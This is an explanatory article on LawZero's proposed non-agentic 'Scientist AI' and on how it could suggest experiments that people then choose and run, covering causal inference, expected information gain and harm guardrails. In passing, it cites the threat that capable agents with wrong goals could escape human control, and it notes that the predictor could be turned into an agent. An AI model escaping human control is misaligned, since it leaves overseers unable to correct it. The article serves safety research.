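# Human-run experiments for a non-agentic scientist AI

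## What is a scientist AI, and what does it leave to people?

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and is designed to have no goals of its own. The proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and from his non-profit, LawZero. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Most leading AI companies are building agents, meaning systems that plan and act to reach goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals reliably, and that a very capable agent with the wrong goals could escape human control. They think a system that only explains and predicts could deliver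 many of the same benefits without that danger.

Science is an obvious but awkward use for such a system, because some evidence comes only from experiments, and running an experiment is a way of acting on the world. Bengio's May 2023 blog post, *AI Scientists*, modeled the system on a theoretical physicist who reads everyone else's results and never does an experiment. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, he wrote that people might ask the system to suggest experiments, but people would decide what to do with the suggestions. By 2025 this had become a research cycle in which the AI proposes experiments and people perform or simulate them.

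### The three components of agency

LawZero's claim that the system is "non-agentic" depends on a particular account of agency. Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives some examples. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

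Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing, but an image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities does not. But if its engineers weight one class of image twice as heavily as another, they give the classifier a preference.

Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. It is the component LawZero wants to keep, since a predictor that understands little is of little use.

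On this account, people risk losing control of a system only if it has all three components. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and have strong desires, but can do almost nothing to act on them. Bengio and colleagues think that removing one component would be enough to prevent most such risks. They restrict two anyway, because agency comes in degrees and safety engineering calls for redundancy. To limit affordances, they allow the system to output only the best available estimate of a probability, so it cannot choose among answers. To prevent goal-directedness, they require that training never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition LawZero calls consequence invariance.

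An AI has some affordances, or means of affecting the world, as long as anyone reads its output. The 2025 paper acknowledges that even an AI sealed inside a test computer can affect the world through its operators. In an experiment, a technician who carries out a protocol the system suggested gives it a way of acting, even if a slow and closely supervised one.

### The designs of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 design has two main parts. A *world model* generates causal theories, which are sets of statements about what causes what, to explain the observations it has received. It does not settle on one theory. It gives each a weight, called the posterior probability, by Bayes' rule:

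P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second, the prior, favours simpler theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

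Suppose the data leave two theories of how a drug works, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first gives a 90 per cent chance that a tissue will respond, and the second gives 20 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The method includes the less likely theory because using only the more likely one would give an overconfident estimate of 0.9. No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network approximates the sum. An additional network, the *experiment generator*, suggests experiments, favouring those likely to distinguish between the competing theories.

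*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rearranges these parts and starts earlier, with the training data. The system sorts every record into two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else counts as a communication act, a record that a source said something. If someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the system treats as fact only that they wrote it.

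Three components then do the work:

- The *Predictor* takes a statement and its context and returns a probability that the statement is true. In the example given in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.
- The *Explainer* proposes further statements that might bear on the query, such as a hidden cause or a step in a proof. The Predictor judges how probable those are, and the system averages over several sets of them to improve its answer. The Explainer can be inventive, because nothing it proposes counts until the Predictor has assessed it.
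- The *Scaffold* is ordinary code around the Predictor. It decides which questions to ask and which outputs to release, and it can withhold an answer when a guardrail check puts the risk of harm too high.

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and its dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If someone later observes what happened after a prediction, that observation can enter the training data only for a later run, as part of a larger dataset. New documents can also serve as context for a particular query, once the system has labelled them in the same way. A laboratory result therefore changes the system's answers only after a person or a program enters it.

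Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Bengio described a rough first version as still to be built.

The idea comes from earlier work on "oracles". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Much of the oracle literature is about how to contain a superintelligence that already exists and may already have goals, whereas LawZero hopes to train a system that never forms them. Such a system would still share a problem with oracles, because its answers would influence the people who read them.

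### Seven jobs in a research cycle

Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fitted all past observations equally well, their system would average across both, with no drive to find the experiment that would decide between them. That drive has to come from someone else. To see who, it helps to split a round of research into seven jobs: forming theories, suggesting experiments, choosing among them, approving the choice, running the experiment, recording the results and retraining the model.

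Suppose researchers want to know whether a compound slows the build-up of a harmful protein in cultured nerve cells. Earlier data show less of the protein in treated cells. The Explainer proposes reasons: the compound may speed up the cell's disposal of the protein, reduce its production, or poison the cells so that fewer survive to make it. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability. The experiment generator suggests tests, including counting the living cells and repeating the treatment with a second drug that blocks disposal. Blocking disposal should abolish the effect if the compound works by speeding up disposal, but not if it works by reducing production.

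At this point people take over. The lead researcher chooses a test based on its cost, the available equipment and which answer would matter most for patients. A safety officer can refuse it. A technician grows the cells, adds the drugs, measures the protein some days later and reports what happened, including anything that went wrong. Under the 2026 labelling rules, the dataset would record the instrument's reading as a fact and the technician's remark that the cells looked unhealthy as something the technician said. Engineers eventually train a new version of the Predictor on the enlarged dataset.

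This is a *human-run loop*, in which an AI suggests experiments and people choose which to run, carry them out and report the results. In a *closed loop*, software chooses each experiment and machines run it, with no human decision between rounds. The table compares both with ordinary science for the same compound.

| Job | Ordinary science | Human-run loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming theories | Researchers | AI, with additions from researchers | Software |
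| Suggesting experiments | Researchers | AI | Software |
| Choosing among them | Lead researcher | Lead researcher | Software |
| Approving | Safety officer or committee | Safety officer or committee, after an automatic harm check | People, once, before the first round |
| Executing | Technician | Technician | Robots that handle liquids, grow cells and take images |
| Recording results | Technician | Technician | Instruments, straight into a database |
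| Retraining | Researchers revise their own views | Engineers start a new training run | Software updates the model between rounds |

Choosing an experiment and approving it are different powers, though they are easy to confuse because one person often does both in the same minute. Someone who only approves experiments can stop them, but the person who chooses them decides what the laboratory will learn next. A researcher who always accepts the software's top suggestion can still veto it but has left the choice to the software.

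Real laboratories also combine features from different columns. A robot may carry out a test that a person picked, which keeps the human judgement and saves labour, or a technician may carry out a test that the software picked. The second arrangement is not a human-run loop, even though people do all the physical work, because in a human-run loop people choose the tests.

Researchers in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes closed-loop research in which scientists choose the experiments and the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Under the stricter definition, this arrangement is much closer to a human-run loop.

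### What is in dispute

One disagreement is about how much time is lost when people run the experiments. As Zitnik points out, a computer can check a candidate answer in mathematics or program search almost instantly and at negligible cost, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The time lost therefore depends on which step is slowest. An afternoon of a researcher's deliberation adds little delay if nerve cells need days to respond to a compound, but a lot if machines could finish hundreds of tests in that afternoon.

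A laboratory that keeps people in the loop may lose to a competitor that does not, even if both would prefer the safer arrangement. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that a non-agentic system would fall behind because competitive AI systems would have to run experiments, gather information and adapt as they go. Bengio does not expect a pure predictor to satisfy the market. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI built on the same principles.

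The hardest of the three disputes is whether the design avoids agency or only moves it. The 2026 paper replies that agency can sit in inspectable Scaffold code or in "external human processes" while the Predictor stays free of goals. Supporters can say this is the purpose of the design, because it puts the goals where people can examine them. A sceptic can reply that the complete system, including the people, still seeks information and acts to get it, and that learning about the world therefore seems to require an agent.

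Bengio's writing shows how little can separate a scientist AI from an agent. In the 2023 post, he named the question-answering network "AI Agent" because a user could ask it how to reach a goal and then act on the reply. The 2025 paper warns that anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. A human-run loop also goes from suggestion to action to observation and back to the system. It differs in having people between those steps, and the difference depends on whether they use their power to choose.

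## Why is observation alone often not enough to learn how the world works?

Records of what has already happened are enough to answer some questions about cause and effect. For many others, records of a system left to itself fit several causal theories equally well, and collecting more records of the same kind never reveals which theory is correct. This is why an AI that learns from records still needs humans to run experiments.

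### Seeing and doing

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming. Pushing its needle down by hand does not bring a storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to show that two probabilities can differ. The chance of a storm on days when someone sees a low reading, written P(storm | low reading), is high. The chance of a storm when someone sets the needle low by hand, written P(storm | do(low reading)), is no higher than on any other day.

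The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *structural causal models* contain one equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and chance. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. The variable then stops responding to its usual causes, so anything that changes as a result must be one of its effects.

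Pearl sorts questions about such a model into three levels:

- *Association* is about what seeing one thing tells us about another. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste and is therefore more likely to buy floss.
- *Intervention* is about what would happen if someone acted. Will my headache go away if I take an aspirin?
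- *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. My headache has gone, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

Observation and experiment can give opposite answers about whether a treatment works. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary population in which 74 per cent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have. The treated group does well largely because most of its members are resistant.

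The same model also implies that about 2 per cent of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No experiment could measure this counterfactual figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that such gaps are normal. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every causal model, the facts at one level do not settle all the facts at the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. Whatever the true model is, some other model produces exactly the same observations but predicts a different result for at least one intervention.

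The theorem therefore rules out any method that correctly answers every question about interventions using only passive observations and no assumptions about the process behind them. Neither infinite data nor a faster computer would help, because the rival models assign exactly the same probability to every possible observation.

But the theorem doesn't rule out answering particular causal questions, especially with the help of assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter is about drawing causal conclusions from observations plus a partly known diagram of what affects what. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that assumptions shrink the set of models under consideration, which may remove rival models that fit the same observations but give different causal answers.

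### Two variables that agree 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a laboratory examines thousands of nerve-cell cultures and records whether the cells in each contain clumps of protein (X = 1 if they do) and whether they are inflamed (Y = 1 if they are). Half the cultures have clumps, half are inflamed, and X equals Y in 80 per cent of them. So 40 per cent of cultures have both, 40 per cent have neither, 10 per cent have only clumps and 10 per cent have only inflammation.

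Three theories fit the laboratory's figures exactly: clumps cause inflammation, inflammation causes clumps, or something hidden causes both. The hidden cause could be a gene variant that is present in half the cultures and always produces clumps. Inflammation would be present when the variant is present, and absent when it is absent, 80 per cent of the time.

| Theory | Chance that Y = 1 on seeing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 on setting X = 1 | Chance that X = 1 on setting Y = 1 |
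|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If inflammation causes clumps, or a gene variant causes both, adding clumps to a dish does not change the rate of inflammation, which stays at one in two.

A system that weighs theories by Bayes' rule, as the Scientist AI would, cannot use passive data to tell these three theories apart. Each new culture is equally probable under all three, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. A prior that favours simple theories may give less weight to the hidden-cause theory, which needs an extra variable, but it does not favour either of the other two, because they are mirror images of each other. If all three start with equal weight, the system puts P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) at (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.6, and will still do so after a hundred million cultures. This average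 is a reasonable summary of the system's uncertainty, but no theory predicts it, since one gives 0.8 and the other two give 0.5.

Now suppose a technician takes fresh dishes, flips a coin for each and adds clumps when it lands heads. If she chose the dishes herself, she might favour ones that were already inflamed. Among the dishes with added clumps, each inflamed dish multiplies the odds that clumps cause inflammation, against either rival explanation, by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and each uninflamed dish multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If 16 out of 20 are inflamed, the odds in favour become about 47 to 1. If only 10 are, the odds become about 87 to 1 against.

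In that second case the laboratory still does not know whether inflammation causes clumps or a hidden cause produces both, since both theories predicted the result. It needs another experiment, in which the technician inflames randomly chosen dishes and looks for clumps. She should find them in 80 per cent of the inflamed dishes if inflammation causes clumps, and in half of them if it does not.

Real systems can mix these possibilities. Clumps might contribute to inflammation while a gene variant contributes to both. Passive data then narrow the answer without settling it. Suppose the technician could add clumps to every culture, and that added clumps act just like natural ones. The half that already had clumps would not change, so the 40 per cent of all cultures with both clumps and inflammation would stay inflamed. Anywhere from none to all of the other half could be inflamed. P(Y = 1 |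 do(X = 1)) therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and further observation cannot narrow that range.

### How many experiments does it take?

With three or more variables, passive data sometimes do reveal the direction of causation. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting, and across all cars the two are unrelated. But among cars that will not start, those with fuel in the tank are more likely to have a flat battery. When two unrelated things become related among cases with a particular outcome, this suggests that both cause the outcome.

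*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) shows the limits of learning causes from observation alone. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without feedback loops, which fall into 11 groups. Perfect passive data can identify the right group but can't distinguish between diagrams within it. Some groups contain only one diagram, so observation is enough to identify it. The largest group contains six, covering every case in which every pair of variables is directly linked.

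They showed that N − 1 experiments are always enough to find the right diagram for N variables, if each experiment randomises at most one variable and N is above two. In the worst case, all N − 1 are needed. (Two variables need two experiments, counting passive observation as one.) The textbook method of varying one factor while holding all the others fixed can take far more. For ten genes, each with a high, medium or low level of activity, it could take 295,245 experiments, whereas randomising one gene at a time takes nine.

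Randomising several variables at once lowers the number again. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough for N variables, rounding down when N is not a power of two. For example, eight variables can each have a different three-digit label made of 0s and 1s. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone, which tests whether the first affects the second. The fourth and final experiment is passive observation, which shows which pairs have a direct link.

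Many laboratories can manipulate only a few things at a time. If each experiment can randomise at most k of N variables, with k less than half of N, the worst case requires (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) experiments. For 1,024 variables, that is 191 experiments with a limit of 16 variables at a time, compared with 1,023 when they are randomised one at a time and 11 with no limit.

These figures depend on strong assumptions:

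- The variables include every common cause, so nothing hidden drives two of them.
- There is no feedback, and the way researchers pick samples does not create false patterns.
- Researchers can randomise any variable.
- The statistical patterns exactly reflect the causal diagram. This excludes cases in which one variable affects another by two routes that happen to cancel out.
- There is enough data to detect those patterns without error.

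An "experiment" here also means a complete randomised study, which might use hundreds of dishes. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their results as the lowest of worst-case bounds. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed, while hidden causes usually raise it. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N experiments on single variables would always be enough, even with hidden causes. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013), in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*, later studied which experiments to choose when a system may have both feedback and unmeasured causes.

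### Learning causes without a new experiment

Researchers often learn about causes without running an experiment, either by adding an assumption to observational data or by finding an intervention that has already taken place.

The simplest assumption is that effects never come before their causes. If clumps always appear before inflammation, and the laboratory dated both correctly, then inflammation cannot have caused the clumps. This would rule out one of the three theories in the example. It would not rule out a hidden cause, which could produce the clumps first and the inflammation later, just as a drop in air pressure lowers a barometer before a storm arrives.

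Another approach assumes that an effect equals some function of its cause plus noise, meaning random variation that does not depend on the cause. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, proved that data which fit this form in one direction rarely fit it in the other.

For example, suppose that 70 per cent of cultures had clumps, and that inflammation was present in 80 per cent of the cultures with clumps and 20 per cent of those without. Predicting inflammation from clumps would then be wrong 20 per cent of the time in either group, but predicting clumps from inflammation would be wrong for about 10 per cent of inflamed cultures and 37 per cent of uninflamed ones. A researcher who assumes that the error rate does not depend on the cause would conclude that the clumps cause the inflammation.

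This method fails in the original example because the mismatch rate is 20 per cent in both directions. *Identifiability of an Integer Modular Acyclic Additive Noise Model* (Suzuki, Inazumi and colleagues, 2014) showed that for two related yes-or-no variables with some noise, the two directions tie only when the cause is present exactly half the time. Given plenty of data, a small departure from half would break the tie.

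Even then, the answer depends on the assumption being correct. Inflammation could produce identical data if it caused clumps through a process with uneven error rates. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) calls additive noise "a very substantive assumption", and a less natural one for discrete data. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij and Peters, 2014) tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables. One of the best methods overall picked the right direction 63 per cent of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

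Sometimes a natural event or an accident changes a variable much as an experimenter would. If a thermostat fails and one incubator overheats while its neighbour does not, the fault acts as an experiment on temperature, provided the cells in the two were otherwise alike. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article says that in such a *natural experiment*, the fault must fully determine the temperature, affect the cells only through temperature, share no cause with the outcome, and leave the outcome's other causes unchanged. If the fault also cut off the incubator's carbon dioxide, the comparison would no longer show what heat does.

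An *instrumental variable* is an outside influence that shifts the suspected cause without fully controlling it. Suppose a school holds a lottery for tutoring, and 60 per cent of winners attend while 10 per cent of losers find a tutor elsewhere. Winning then raises attendance by 50 percentage points. If winners score 5 points higher than losers on average, dividing 5 by 0.5 gives an effect of 10 points for the pupils whose attendance depended on the lottery. The calculation assumes that the draw was random, that winning changed scores only through tutoring, and that winning discouraged nobody from attending.

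The most important exception for a scientist AI is that people have already done and recorded a great many experiments. A system that never acts can still learn from data full of interventions. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019), which Bengio co-wrote, gives an example. The software it describes recovered causal diagrams from simulated systems without choosing which variable to disturb or how. It started with observations of the undisturbed system, then scored possible diagrams by how well they predicted what happened after each intervention.

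Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested how much a learner can gain from records of experiments. They trained an agent to imitate an expert working on systems of five variables, A to E. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as high as possible. D never affected E in the training examples. When the researchers gave the agent new systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, it found the link by intervening and scored close to the best possible result. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of them relevant, the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

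Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned how to experiment from records alone, but in follow-up tests they found that it could not learn the links in new systems just by watching and had to intervene on them. A scientist AI trained on the literature could likewise become good at designing experiments and would know the results of old ones. But someone or something would still have to make a new intervention to answer a causal question that existing data and reasonable assumptions leave open.

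### Does it matter who intervenes?

A record of an intervention helps only if the learner knows that someone intervened. Suppose inflammation causes clumps, but in half of the laboratory's records a technician decided by coin flip whether the culture would have clumps, and didn't note it. Clumps and inflammation would be both present or both absent in 80 per cent of the untouched cultures and 50 per cent of the others, or 65 per cent overall. A learner that treated all the records as passive observations would see a weaker relationship, which any of the three theories could explain. If the interventions were labelled, it would see that adding clumps made no difference to inflammation.

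Knowing exactly what an intervention changed also matters, although software can sometimes infer it. When Ke and colleagues hid the target of each intervention, their software selected the variable its model then predicted worst, and performed nearly as well as when it was given the target. But the software still had information about which data came from a disturbed system, and they note that no theorem guarantees success when the target is unknown.

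In a human-run loop, the people who did the work would supply the labels. The Predictor would have to estimate whether those labels were true, as it would with anything else a technician reports.

The mathematical definition of an intervention does not specify who or what carries it out. The expression do(X = 1) gives a variable and a value, and the definition requires only that the change come from outside the system under study. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* article, an intervention has "no essential connection with human action". A technician, a robot and a broken thermostat that changed the same variable in the same way would provide the same evidence. The need for interventions therefore does not by itself show that learning needs an agent.

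## How would the AI work out which experiment to suggest?

Once a laboratory knows that a question needs an intervention, it still has to choose which one to make. The researchers studying the compound and the nerve cells could block the cells' disposal of the protein, vary the dose, change the timing or do thousands of other things. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, the system estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true, and suggests experiments with high estimates.

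### How much would an experiment teach?

The usual measure comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 applied Claude Shannon's theory of information to the design of experiments. Shannon had measured uncertainty by a quantity called entropy:

H(theories) = −Σ P(theory) × log₂ P(theory)

Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one theory has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If one is certain, it is zero. Lindley's measure, now usually called *expected information gain*, is the entropy before an experiment minus the average entropy after it:

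Gain(experiment) = H(theories) − Σ P(outcome | experiment) × H(theories | outcome, experiment)

Nobody knows the result in advance, so the formula averages over the possible outcomes, weighting each by the probability the system assigns to it.

Suppose two equally likely explanations remain for how the compound works: it speeds up the cells' disposal of the protein, or it reduces production. Experiment 1 blocks disposal and checks whether the compound stops working. Blocking drugs are imperfect, so the probability of a positive result is 0.9 if the disposal theory is true and 0.1 if the production theory is true. Experiment 2 measures a gene only loosely connected to disposal, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

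In experiment 1, a positive result would raise the probability of the disposal theory to 0.9, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. Either way, the entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits of information. In experiment 2, the probability of the favoured theory would reach only 0.6, which would leave 0.97 bits of entropy and a gain of 0.03, so experiment 1 would provide about 18 times as much information.

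The gain also depends on what the laboratory already knows. If experiment 1 comes out positive, the expected gain from running it again is only 0.21 bits. A negative result the second time would increase uncertainty by returning the theories to equal weight, but averaged over the possible results, an experiment never increases uncertainty.

A result can be unpredictable without being informative. If both theories gave a positive result a 50% chance, nobody could predict the outcome, but it could not favour either theory, so the gain would be zero. In the earlier example of protein clumps and inflammation, observing another culture without intervening had a gain of exactly zero for the same reason, whereas adding clumps to a randomly chosen dish had a gain of about 0.06 bits.

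### From a formula to a generator

The calculation is easy for two theories and two experiments. But a laboratory that can combine cell types, drugs, doses and timings has far too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training two neural networks. The first takes a description of an experiment and estimates the gain, and the second generates experiments with high estimated gains.

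The estimator learns from synthetic data. Each training example takes three draws:

1. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system draws a theory that bears on the experiment from its posterior, so it draws probable theories more often.
3. It draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone performs the experiment.

The system then works out how much more probable the outcome is under that theory than on average across all the theories:

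log₂ [P(outcome | theory, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment)]

For experiment 1, the outcome agrees with the drawn theory 90 per cent of the time and scores log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85. Otherwise it scores log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32. The average is 0.53, the same gain as before. The estimator learns to predict this score from the description of the experiment alone. Because it isn't given the drawn theory or outcome, its best prediction under the usual squared-error training is the average score, which is the gain. Once trained, it can rate a new experiment in a single step instead of simulating many combinations of theory and outcome.

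Nobody carries out an experiment during this training. All the outcomes are the system's own predictions, so the estimator inherits any mistakes in them.

The generator would be a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a method that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds something through a series of choices, and it is trained to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to that result's score. Here the result is an experiment and the score is its estimated gain.

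Suppose a laboratory has only four possible experiments. It can use nerve cells at a low dose (gain 0.5 bits) or a high dose (0.1), or supporting cells at a low dose (0.3) or a high dose (0.1). The generator should choose nerve cells 60 per cent of the time, because they account for 0.6 of the total gain of 1.0 bits. When it chooses nerve cells, it should then choose the low dose five times in six. It therefore picks the best experiment half the time, which matches that experiment's share of the total gain.

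To make the first choice well, the network has to learn how much gain each option could lead to. This quantity is the "flow" in the name. Training adjusts the network until the flow into each partly finished design equals the flow out of it. Training can use samples, so it doesn't have to list every experiment.

### Should it always suggest the best experiment?

With only experiments 1 and 2 to choose from, a rule that picks the experiment with the largest gain would always suggest experiment 1. Sampling in proportion to gain would suggest experiment 1 about 95 per cent of the time and experiment 2 the other 5 per cent. Sampling would lower the average gain slightly, from 0.53 bits to 0.50.

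In return, the laboratory gets variety, which is useful because a lead researcher who wants ten suggestions to choose from has little use for ten versions of the same one. Variety also protects against errors in the estimator, because picking the design with the highest estimate out of a hundred thousand tends to select one whose estimate is too high.

Proportional sampling does badly when there are many weak experiments. If the laboratory had one experiment as good as experiment 1 and a thousand like experiment 2, the good one would come up in fewer than 2 per cent of draws. Cubing each gain before sampling would raise that to 86 per cent. Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability of choosing an experiment increase with its gain, which permits such adjustments.

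Bits of information also leave out cost. Suppose experiment 1 takes 40 days of a technician's time and experiment 2 takes one. Experiment 1 then gains 0.013 bits per day and experiment 2 gains 0.029, so the choice changes. (Forty runs of experiment 2 would not gain forty times as much, since there is only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove and each run tends to add less than the last. Together they would gain about 0.65 bits, still more than one run of experiment 1.)

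Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI itself as a guardrail on the generator, to keep it from suggesting dangerous or unethical experiments. Suppose experiment 1 has a 2 per cent chance of exposing staff to a toxic vapour, experiment 2 has a 0.01 per cent chance, and the laboratory sets a limit of 1 per cent. The guardrail would block experiment 1 however informative it was. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from each experiment's score, for example 10 bits multiplied by the chance of harm.

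| Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits | 1 |
| Sampling in proportion to gain | 95% | 5% | Usually 1 |
| Highest gain per technician day | 0.013 bits | 0.029 bits | 2 |
| Highest gain within a 1% limit on harm | Blocked | 0.03 bits | 2 |
| Highest gain after a penalty for harm | 0.33 bits | 0.03 bits | 1 |

If the AI applies a penalty for risk to the staff, enough expected information can outweigh that risk, whereas a fixed limit rules out any experiment that exceeds it, however informative. People have to set the penalty or the limit, because experimental data can't determine what it should be. Whether a component that ranks experiments this way has a goal of its own is a separate question.

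### What does choosing one test at a time save?

Suppose the laboratory wants to find the dose at which the compound starts to kill cells, to within one part in 1,024 of the possible range. Each test shows, without error, whether a dose is above or below the threshold. If the researchers must choose all the doses in advance, they need to test 1,023 evenly spaced doses to be sure of that precision.

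If the experimenters can wait for each result, they need only ten tests. They test the middle dose, discard the half of the range that cannot contain the threshold, and then test the middle of what remains. Each test halves the range, so ten tests divide it by 1,024.

Choosing tests by expected information gain leads to the same procedure. If every position is equally likely at the start, the uncertainty is 10 bits. Testing the middle dose gains 1 bit, the most any yes-or-no test can. Testing the lowest dose on the grid would gain about 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

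An adaptive search needs fewer tests but can take longer. If cells take three days to respond, ten tests in sequence take thirty days, whereas 1,023 dishes tested together take three. A laboratory could compromise by testing 31 doses in the first round and 31 more within the interval that the first round identifies, which takes 62 tests and six days. Noise also makes adaptive searches harder, because one wrong result near the start sends a simple halving search into the wrong half of the range. A more careful search would repeat the test or keep some probability on the half that the result counted against.

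Always choosing the most informative next experiment can produce a poor sequence. Calibrating a new microscope reveals nothing about how a compound works, but it may make every later experiment more informative. The 2025 proposal scores experiments one at a time, so the calibration would score zero unless the designers changed the scoring method. A researcher who chose the experiments could add the calibration themselves.

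### What can go wrong with the calculation?

The calculation considers only theories the system has thought of. Suppose the compound works in a third way, not on the list, and experiment 1 comes out positive half the time. Each positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the disposal theory by nine, and each negative result divides them by nine. After 100 runs, one kind of result will typically outnumber the other by about eight. The odds will then be about 43 million to one in favour of a false theory. The estimated gain from another run will be close to zero, so the system will have no reason to suggest one.

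Getting 54 positive results in 100 would be a clear warning about a theory that predicts 90, because that result would have almost no chance of occurring if the theory were true. But comparing the two theories only shows which one fits the data better. A person or a program also has to check whether either fits well, and propose new theories if neither does.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing experiments. A language model proposes rival theories and revises them as results arrive. While confidence in the leading theory is low, the system looks for experiments whose results the theories disagree about most. Once confidence is high, it chooses experiments that refine the leading theory.

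They tested the system on simulated problems with a fixed budget of experiments, using the small language model GPT-4o-mini. On physics problems with altered laws, it recovered the correct form of the equation 68 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a Bayesian method that chose experiments to reduce uncertainty. On gene networks, it recovered the whole network 31 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the best rival method. The strongest rivals that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match it, depending on the type of problem.

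Their chemistry problems are the closest test of what happens when the right theory is missing from the candidates. The Bayesian method recovered 78 per cent of the easy reaction laws, compared with 56 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab. On the hard problems, which used mechanisms beyond the standard textbook ones, the Bayesian method recovered none and LLM-AutoSciLab recovered 43 per cent. Kabra and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian method's set of candidate theories was too narrow.

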